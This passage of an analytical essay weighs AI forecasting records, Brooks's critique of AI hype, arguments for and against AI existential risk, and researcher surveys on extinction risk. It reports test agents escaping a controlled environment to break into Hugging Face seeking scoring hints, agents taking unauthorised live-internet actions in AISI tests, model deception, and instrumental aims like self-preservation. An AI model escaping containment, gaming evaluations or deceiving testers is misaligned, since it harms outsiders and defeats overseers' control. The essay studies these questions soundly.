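| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But an unexpectedly good generation of models raises many scores together, so the results are better evidence that both groups misjudged the general pace of progress than that they made four separate mistakes. The domain experts came from several fields, so their figures may not represent AI specialists alone.

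The experts' lead on AI does not necessarily mean that they understood technology better. They expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which the tournament also covered, and this made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

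The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also notes that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change would have failed badly on AI benchmarks.

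The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI. The panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed.

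The five-year gap is based on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The best earlier models had solved one each, though not all the same one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than a score of 14% would have meant. Three extra problems are weak evidence of a major misjudgement, even though the error is in the same direction as in the tournament.

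Panellists also predicted METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey began in April 2026, the longest horizon for 80% reliability on software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained. The forecasts could still prove about right, but most of the growth they expected by December appeared within three weeks of the survey's start.

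Brooks wrote in 2017 that people were overestimating AI's effects in the short run, as they had in the 1960s and 1980s. Recorded forecasts of AI test scores since 2021, by contrast, have mostly been too low, among both specialists and superforecasters.

### When general AI will arrive

Forecasts of broader abilities have a different history. In his 2014 essay on Robohub, Brooks cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's review of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would reach human level. They found that people strongly tended to predict it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, whenever they made the prediction, and that experts' predictions were no different from other people's. All the predictions whose dates had passed were too early. Brooks concluded that no one knows when it will arrive and that people just guess. The same criticism applies to his own estimate that it will take centuries.

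The institute's panel gives dates in the same range. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, which are 24 and 21 years after the survey. These intervals are a reason not to treat the dates as precise, though they don't make the dates wrong.

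The panel has recently raised its expectations of AI's impact. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its members to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated results on AI benchmarks by more than the experts had, also raised their average more.

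AI progress has so far been slower than in the best-known recent forecast of very rapid progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and it later revised this to "more like 75%". At those rates, a development that the scenario placed two years away would take about 37 months at the lower rate and 32 at the higher one.

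The group graded its own work, and one year of results is not enough to tell whether AI will automate research at all. But the overestimate is moderate, and much smaller than Simon and Newell's error about chess. Unlike their forecast, the scenario drew heavily on trends across many models rather than on one impressive result. Its largest inference is still from tasks that researchers have measured to the whole job of AI research.

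Most forecasts of human-level AI that have come due overestimated the pace of progress. Forecasts that place human-level AI decades or centuries away have not come due, so nobody can yet tell whether they underestimate that pace.

### How fast AI spreads

Forecasts of when people will use a technology have also been too early in most of these cases, and driverless cars provide the most examples. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen gave a date that has since passed, and by his count none of those had come true by January 2026, even late. He chose the predictions himself and does not count cars that need remote help, so a more lenient judge might accept that some came true, but only after their predicted dates.

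The demonstrations that inspired such predictions were real. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. He rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012, and Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small share of the city's cars. He argues that people confuse several speeds of change. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which improvements may come every six months. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of large-scale use. People who see improvements every six months may expect hospitals and factories to change just as quickly.

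When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people had made it in all his earlier examples. But his figure of twenty years for software is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using within three years of its release. They already had the phones and computers they needed, and could try it without changing how they worked. Reorganising work around AI takes longer, which may be one reason software releases rose much less than coding activity in the study by Demirer and colleagues.

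## Whether arguments for AI risk depend on the inference

A person can be wrong about when a technology will arrive and still be right about what it would do. Brooks traces fear of AI to an overestimate of what AI systems can do, but worried people argue in at least four ways:

| Argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A striking success | An AI system has done something that people need general intelligence to do. General AI is therefore near, and it would be dangerous. |
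| Trends | AI abilities have grown at a measurable rate. They will keep growing until AI can outdo people at whatever keeps people in control. |
| The conditional argument | If developers build systems that are more capable than people at most things, and those systems have mistaken goals, people will find them hard to control. |
| Harm from narrow skill | A system, or someone using it, can do great harm with skill in one area and without anything like human competence. |

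Only the argument from a striking success needs the inference that Brooks criticises.

### Conclusions drawn from one success

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* treats his post as a reaction to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof. Even if it were correct, it would show success only in mathematics, and in work done with a professional mathematician. Anyone who took it as a sign that AI would soon surpass people at everything would be making the mistake Brooks describes.

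However, the news outlet itself connected the two events. Wang's own post predicted that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. That prediction has to be judged on the evidence about AI research.

Some of the people most worried about AI are wary of arguing from single successes. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of existential risk from AI for more than twenty years. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that because Deep Blue's techniques did not generalise easily, observers of its victory over Kasparov should mostly have concluded that chess was easier than it looked.

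He also explained why early successes tend to mislead. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires of a machine. Among the tasks that seem to require a lot, programs will first manage those that require the least, which are the ones people misjudged most. AI's first impressive achievements are therefore a biased sample of these tasks.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different. He judged from the paper describing its design that its makers had applied fairly general techniques to Go, and so he raised his estimate of what such techniques would achieve. Although he inferred wider ability from a narrow success, he based the inference on how the system worked, not on what else a person who played Go that well could do, so Brooks's objection does not apply to him. He did not claim to know how long after a Go victory general AI would arrive, and wrote that finding out would require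 statistics from a thousand Earths.

### Pinker and Musk on narrow and general AI

In February 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker drew a reassuring conclusion about AI from a narrow system, the self-driving car. He said on a *Wired* podcast that if Elon Musk were serious about the threat from AI, he would stop building self-driving cars, "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see". Pinker added that Musk was not worried about his cars deciding to drive across parks and mow people down.

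Musk replied on Twitter that even Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI. He wrote that general AI would have a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function", roughly a goal that places no limit on what the system might do to achieve it. Morris (2018) sided with Musk in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker* and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly".

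Musk was right that a well-behaved car is weak evidence about a system that could choose its own methods for many kinds of task. His reply also shows that not everyone who fears AI confuses narrow systems with general ones, since he relied on the difference. But he assumed that general AI would have an open-ended goal, and more computing power does not by itself make a system general.

Pinker's remark is close to a better argument. Engineers make self-driving cars avoid pedestrians because nobody could sell a car that didn't, and they may build safety into more general systems for the same reason. That argument depends on how companies develop products, so the fact that a car is a narrow system doesn't weaken it.

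### Extending a trend

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that if trends continue, AI systems capable of all remote work, or even of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year, though he added that they might not. An argument from trends draws on many systems over several years rather than on one impressive result.

Brooks separately objects that it relies on what he calls "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential growth will continue. When he was raising money for research at MIT, he showed sponsors how much storage a $400 iPod had. It had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPod on sale that year held 128. Once an iPod could hold a person's whole music collection, buyers stopped asking for more. Growth can also stop at a physical limit, or it may never have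 been exponential. Brooks thought AI progress was not exponential, because the success of deep learning was an isolated event and nothing guaranteed that others would follow on schedule.

AI test scores have since kept rising, and recorded forecasts of them have mostly been too low. Brooks's warning still applies to anyone who extends a trend without a reason to think its causes will last.

His distinction between performance and competence weakens a different part of the argument. The measured trends mostly concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Nobody has measured progress towards overthrowing governments, so forecasters who extend the trends to that ability have to assume that measured and unmeasured skills will grow together. The correlations among LLMs' benchmark scores support that assumption to some extent, but much less for tasks unlike those in the benchmarks.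 This weaker support is a good reason to be less certain about dates, but not to expect progress to stop.

Yudkowsky objected to the opposite inference, from the weakness of current AI to the conclusion that general AI is decades away. Specialists who draw this conclusion, he wrote, often explain how hard their work is and how stupid their systems still are. He argued that researchers in five years will have better tools, so the difficulty of working with today's tools is a poor guide to what they will achieve. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first such reaction.

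Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, and he accepted that people have also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away. The cases show that even the people closest to an invention can badly misjudge how far off it is, but not that they usually do.

At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that general AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored between 50% and 60%, and he was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, still below his threshold. Yudkowsky's point was that most of the panel could not name anything, although they had been confident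 about a much longer period.

### If developers build such systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered Brooks and others in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), part of a discussion on the website Edge. Brooks had suggested that AI of the relevant kind was centuries away. Russell replied that a breakthrough can come within hours of an expert's dismissal. He cited Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", the day before Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction.

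But Russell's main argument does not depend on dates. He agreed that many arguments for AI risk were unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He was concerned about systems that are very good at choosing actions to achieve a goal. The people who set the goal may leave out something they care about, and a system that can change what they left out will often push it to an extreme.

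Suppose a factory and a town each get 50 units of water a day. A system controls the supply, and its goal is to maximise the factory's output, which rises with every unit of water. The goal does not include the town's needs. A system that can find only small improvements might move 10 units to the factory and leave the town with 40. A system that finds the best solution will move all 50 and leave the town with none. Both systems have the same goal, but the more capable one does more harm.

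Russell's argument does not require the malevolent AI that Brooks dismissed in his 2014 essay on Robohub. Brooks suggested there that the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot in use. When it detects the sound of dirt, it circles the spot until the sound stops, but it does not distinguish people from other obstacles. Russell's argument concerns systems that would be far more capable than a Roomba but could be just as indifferent to people.

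The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two of its main premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal, so a system would not give up a silly goal just because it had become more intelligent. The second, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals will share some intermediate aims, such as improving themselves, staying in operation and keeping their goals unchanged, because these help with almost any goal. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Bostrom and Russell both defend a version of instrumental convergence and include acquiring resources among the shared aims.

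None of these premises is about present systems, so Brooks could be right about image labellers, or about LLMs, without affecting the conditional argument. His argument bears only on how likely the condition is to be met. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that developers will build such systems this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, the risk is 5%. If Brooks persuades them that current AI had impressed them too much, they might lower the 50% to 20%, but they would have no reason to change the 10%. The risk would then be 2%.

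Another part of Brooks's 2017 essay contains a better objection to the conditional argument. He imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would see it give light, play music and do arithmetic. Newton could not guess that it needed recharging, and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people who imagine general AI are in the same position. They do not know its limits, so they assume it has none, and when he expresses doubt they tell him he does not understand how powerful it will be.

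This is a fair criticism of anyone who credits future AI with unlimited powers. The conditional argument requires only a system that can outplan the people trying to stop it, but nobody has shown how to build such a system either.

Other critics question the premises themselves. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk, which needs something like the claim that a system would seek so much power that people permanently lost control. That claim does not follow from the weaker one that more resources might help with nearly any goal. This criticism could be correct even if AI systems turned out to be as general as people.

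### The paperclip objection

A thought experiment often used to illustrate the conditional argument describes a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Brooks granted that machines can have badly designed goals. For instance, someone who has just bought an airline ticket may see advertisements for flights to the same city for days. But he argued that the paperclip machine could never exist, because a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing for the people who set its goal.

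Critics can answer that Brooks is making the inference he warns against. We would expect a person who could outwit governments to also understand ordinary harm, because those abilities go together in people. By Brooks's own argument, we cannot assume the same of machines.

This answer is too simple, because some abilities are linked by more than human biology. To subvert a society, a system would have to predict what people would notice, believe and resist. It could hardly do that without knowing a lot about what they want, so Brooks is probably right that it would understand the harm.

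But an agent can understand a harm and still cause it. A swindler knows what the victim stands to lose and uses that knowledge to plan the fraud. The paperclip machine could likewise understand that its makers never wanted this and still have no goal except paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* relates this point to the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason serves our passions and cannot produce them.

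Müller and Cannon make a more careful objection of the same kind, arguing that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders mean general intelligence when they say that AI may surpass us, but instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, when they say that intelligence is compatible with any goal. A generally intelligent system might also consider whether its goal was worth pursuing, and abandon a pointless one.

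*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defends the original argument. One possible reply is that instrumental intelligence would be dangerous enough if it covered a wide range of tasks. Another is that a system reflecting on its goal would have to judge it by some standard, and if its only standard were the number of paperclips, the goal would meet that standard.

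*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. In living things the two evolved together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This explains why we find no animals like the paperclip machine, but AI systems do not evolve by natural selection. LLMs may acquire some human values from the human writing they learn from, but they also learn from it how people deceive and exploit one another.

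The best defence of Brooks concerns how such a machine could come about. He argued that people would first meet less capable machines that were annoying, then grumpy, then mildly belligerent, and would change both the machines and their surroundings long before any machine could threaten everyone. He also doubted that a program could quickly take over the world's factories, where changing the flow of information can take consultants and electricians weeks. He expected people to be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come".

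### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop a similar defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones. They imagine someone telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so a machine that literal would never get control of anything important.

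A system that behaved well only during testing could still pass the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can detect deception by examining the inside of a system and by using other AI, and that safeguards such as financial controls and secure computer networks would limit the damage. Those who fear superintelligence expect a sufficiently capable system to defeat all these measures. This disagreement is about whether the people checking can keep up with such a system, and it does not depend on Brooks's inference.

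Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so their argument does not assume that AI will stay narrow. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and think that people can stop capable systems from acquiring too much power. Humans became powerful through technology, with little change in their biology, and AI could extend their power in the same way. Human control would be harder to maintain if AI systems became much better than people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction is wrong, their case for human control is weaker.

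They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, the most speculative risk they consider. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. In an interview with Mounk (2026), *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said existential threats were a valid worry and he was glad people were studying them. He still expected bottlenecks to spread AI's effects over decades.

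*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is correct, since a dangerous technology could also spread slowly to begin with. Gradual adoption gives people time to notice problems, but they still have to find solutions.

### Harm without general intelligence

Slow adoption does not protect against people who want to do harm. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined a cheap assassination drone that anyone could print. He argued that it would make no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent the drones out. Lanier wanted people to stop worrying about AI taking over and start controlling dangerous devices. But his example also supports concern about narrow systems, because the drones would be just as dangerous if the program directing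 them could not understand what a person is.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the risk of attackers using AI from their argument about slow adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI. The danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover from them.

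They are fairly optimistic about computer security, because automated tools have been better than people at finding software weaknesses for years and are now used mainly for defence. But they acknowledge that the arrival of the internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They think AI might upset it again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

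In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (Mounk, 2026) describes how the agents left a controlled environment meant to keep them off the internet and searched for solutions and hints to help them do well. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

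The breach is evidence that AI agents can harm outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal, without hostility and without being asked to. Russell predicts this kind of behaviour from capable systems whose goals leave something out. The breach also exposes a weakness in the idea that testing will catch bad behaviour before it does harm, because the harm happened during the test. But people detected the breach and stopped it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

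Breaking into computers is one area of skill, and it is easier to train for because developers can easily check whether a model has succeeded. Inferring from the breach that the agents had general intelligence would be the mistake Brooks describes. The breach is also not evidence that AI could cause human extinction, since an attack on one company falls far short of that.

In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. This is the company's own judgement about one kind of danger, and it is a good reason to take seriously the damage the model could do if someone misused it or if it exceeded its instructions. The designation does not measure how well Astra would do at unrelated tasks or whether it would seek power.

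The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a smaller set of tests. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who reported the results, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Of the 19 recorded actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. How developers train a model may therefore matter a great deal, although a single challenge cannot show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

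Jerry Kaplan, the AI specialist whom Mounk interviewed about the Hugging Face breach, was not alarmed by it. He compared the risk that AI will wipe out humanity to the risk that aliens will land tomorrow and decide to wipe us out. Russell has used aliens to argue the opposite, saying that if we knew they were going to land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. Kaplan assumes that the danger is very unlikely, whereas Russell assumes that it is coming.

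Kaplan thinks the danger is unlikely, but not because AI is narrow. He has argued that we may already have something like artificial general intelligence. He credits present systems with far more general ability than Brooks does, but is no more afraid of them than Brooks is.

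## Surveys of AI researchers about risk

Kaplan, Russell and Brooks are all AI specialists, and they disagree about the danger. In July 2017, Brooks claimed that the people who warn of existential risk do not work in AI. Taken literally, this is false, because Russell works in AI and gives such warnings. A more charitable reading is that most people who work in AI do not share the fear. Quoting individual specialists can't settle whether that is true; it requires a survey that asks a large number of them specifically about risk.

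### A poll about timing

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a short questionnaire given to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years after machines reached a high level of intelligence, and thought there was about a one in three chance that this would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

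Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, doubted that these groups represented the leading researchers in the field. Some of the respondents had come from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, whose participants might take such ideas more seriously than most. In March 2016 he polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title that the association gives to senior researchers for their contributions. He asked them when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Of the 193 fellows who received the question, 80 replied, or 41%:

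| When we will achieve superintelligence | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016).

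Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. Bostrom had also written in his book that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

In Etzioni's poll, a fellow who expects superintelligence in 40 years and sees a 20% chance of catastrophe would count as unconcerned. A fellow who expects it in 15 years and is sure it will be harmless would count as one of the few who might be worried. The poll's third answer also covers everything from 26 years to many centuries, and many people worry about what will happen in 26 years.

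The 20 fellows who answered "never" had no reason to fear superintelligence, since they thought it would never exist. The poll is therefore fair evidence that at least a quarter of the fellows who replied were not worried about it. It does not show what the other three quarters thought about the danger.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers about risk directly since 2016. It writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences, so its respondents work in AI by any ordinary definition, although publishing a paper is not the same as getting a product to work, which is the experience Brooks stressed. The first survey covered two conferences, and the 2023 one covered six conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions stayed almost the same from one survey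 to the next, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Survey | Researchers who replied | Share of those contacted | Median chance of human extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | about 10% | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a broad question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The later surveys kept this question and added questions specifically about extinction.

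In 2023, the most widely used direct question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered it.

The mean and the median differ so much because a minority gave very high answers. If ten respondents answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%. Only two of them would have answered 5%, while four would have answered 10% or more and two would have answered zero.

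The researchers who replied to the survey had no shared estimate of the risk, but much of the press coverage missed this. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The news site IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but it was the median. The median alone doesn't show whether most researchers agreed on 5% or were split between those who saw no danger and those who saw a great deal.

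The spread of answers is more useful for testing whether AI researchers are unworried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. People who give such an outcome a 10% chance are probably not unworried about it. On most versions of the question, however, more than half of respondents gave less than 10%.

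In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from machines that outdo people at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) therefore held both views. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. A researcher's enthusiasm for AI, or decision to work on it, is therefore a poor sign of whether that researcher is worried about it.

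Respondents also worried about harms other than extinction. AI Impacts asked them about eleven harmful scenarios over the next 30 years, and for each scenario at least a third thought substantial or extreme concern was justified. More than half thought so about AI spreading misinformation.

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 who took part a year earlier. The Czech technology site Smartmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that 1,489 researchers answered the question about the probability of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

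The median doubled, but the mean rose by less than two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers. In 2023, at least 41% of respondents answered 10% or more on each of the direct questions. The median reaches 10% once half of them do, so fewer than one in ten would have had to change their answer. The group of respondents also changed between surveys, and the response rate fell.

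The results were published after a delay. These researchers answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before OpenAI classed one of its models at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the results are not evidence of how the field reacted to either event.

### What a change of wording does

In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of the direct question and gave each respondent one of them. The first was about extinction or disempowerment caused by advances in AI, with no time limit. The second was about the same outcome within the next 100 years. The third was about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third.

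These estimates are inconsistent. Any disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is also a disaster caused by advances in AI, so the third outcome can't be more likely than the first. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group asked the narrower question gave a higher estimate than a similar group asked the broader one. Psychologists have found the same effect with many other events. People often rate an event as more likely when its description includes how it might happen.

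The time limit changed respondents' answers less than it should have if most of the danger lies in the distant future. Respondents may have thought that nearly all of the danger falls within the next hundred years. Or they may have had only a rough sense that the risk was small but real, and answered 5% whatever the period.

On the broad question about good and bad outcomes, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with between 41% and 51% on the direct questions. The format may explain some of this gap. The broad question required respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, so any probability they gave to extinction had to come from another outcome. The direct questions asked for a single number and didn't require that trade-off.

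AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the project's methods, stresses how similar the results were across questions. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four questions about outcomes like extinction, and the median answer was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the other. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a single loaded question, but all four questions could still share a bias. Each asked people to put a number on something that has never happened, and few AI researchers have any practice at that.

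A difference between 5% and 10%, whether between two years or two groups, therefore means little. Under every wording, a large minority or about half of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%, which is harder to explain away.

### Researchers who did not reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond, and their opinions might differ from those of the researchers who did. Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future, but sceptics who are tired of hearing about extinction might also welcome the chance to object.

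We can work out how strong this effect would have to be from the newest survey, in which about a tenth of those contacted replied and the median answer was 10%. For every 1,000 researchers contacted, about 100 replied, and at least 50 of them gave an answer of 10% or higher. Suppose that exactly 50 did, but that only 200 of the 1,000 held this view. Then 25% of those 200 replied, compared with about 6% of the other 800. Worried researchers would have to have been four times as likely to reply as everyone else.

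About 745 of the 1,489 published AI researchers who answered the question put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If these worried researchers were as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be one half. If they were only half as likely to reply, it would be two thirds. The lowest possible share is 5% of those contacted, which would be the case if every worried researcher replied. Non-response therefore leaves it unclear whether worried researchers are a majority or a minority.

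The researchers looked for such a bias in the 2023 survey and, in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that most groups responded at similar rates. This is only partly reassuring, because a researcher's published record can show where they work or how long they have been publishing, but rarely what they think about extinction. Nobody could therefore check directly whether worried people were more likely to reply.

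### Academics, industry and safety researchers

A single average for all AI researchers could hide large differences between those who study AI safety and those who build systems. Field (2025) looked for such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe). He sent a questionnaire to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. All the respondents had either taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year.

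Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In his survey, AGI meant AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. These are the average answers to five of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
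| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
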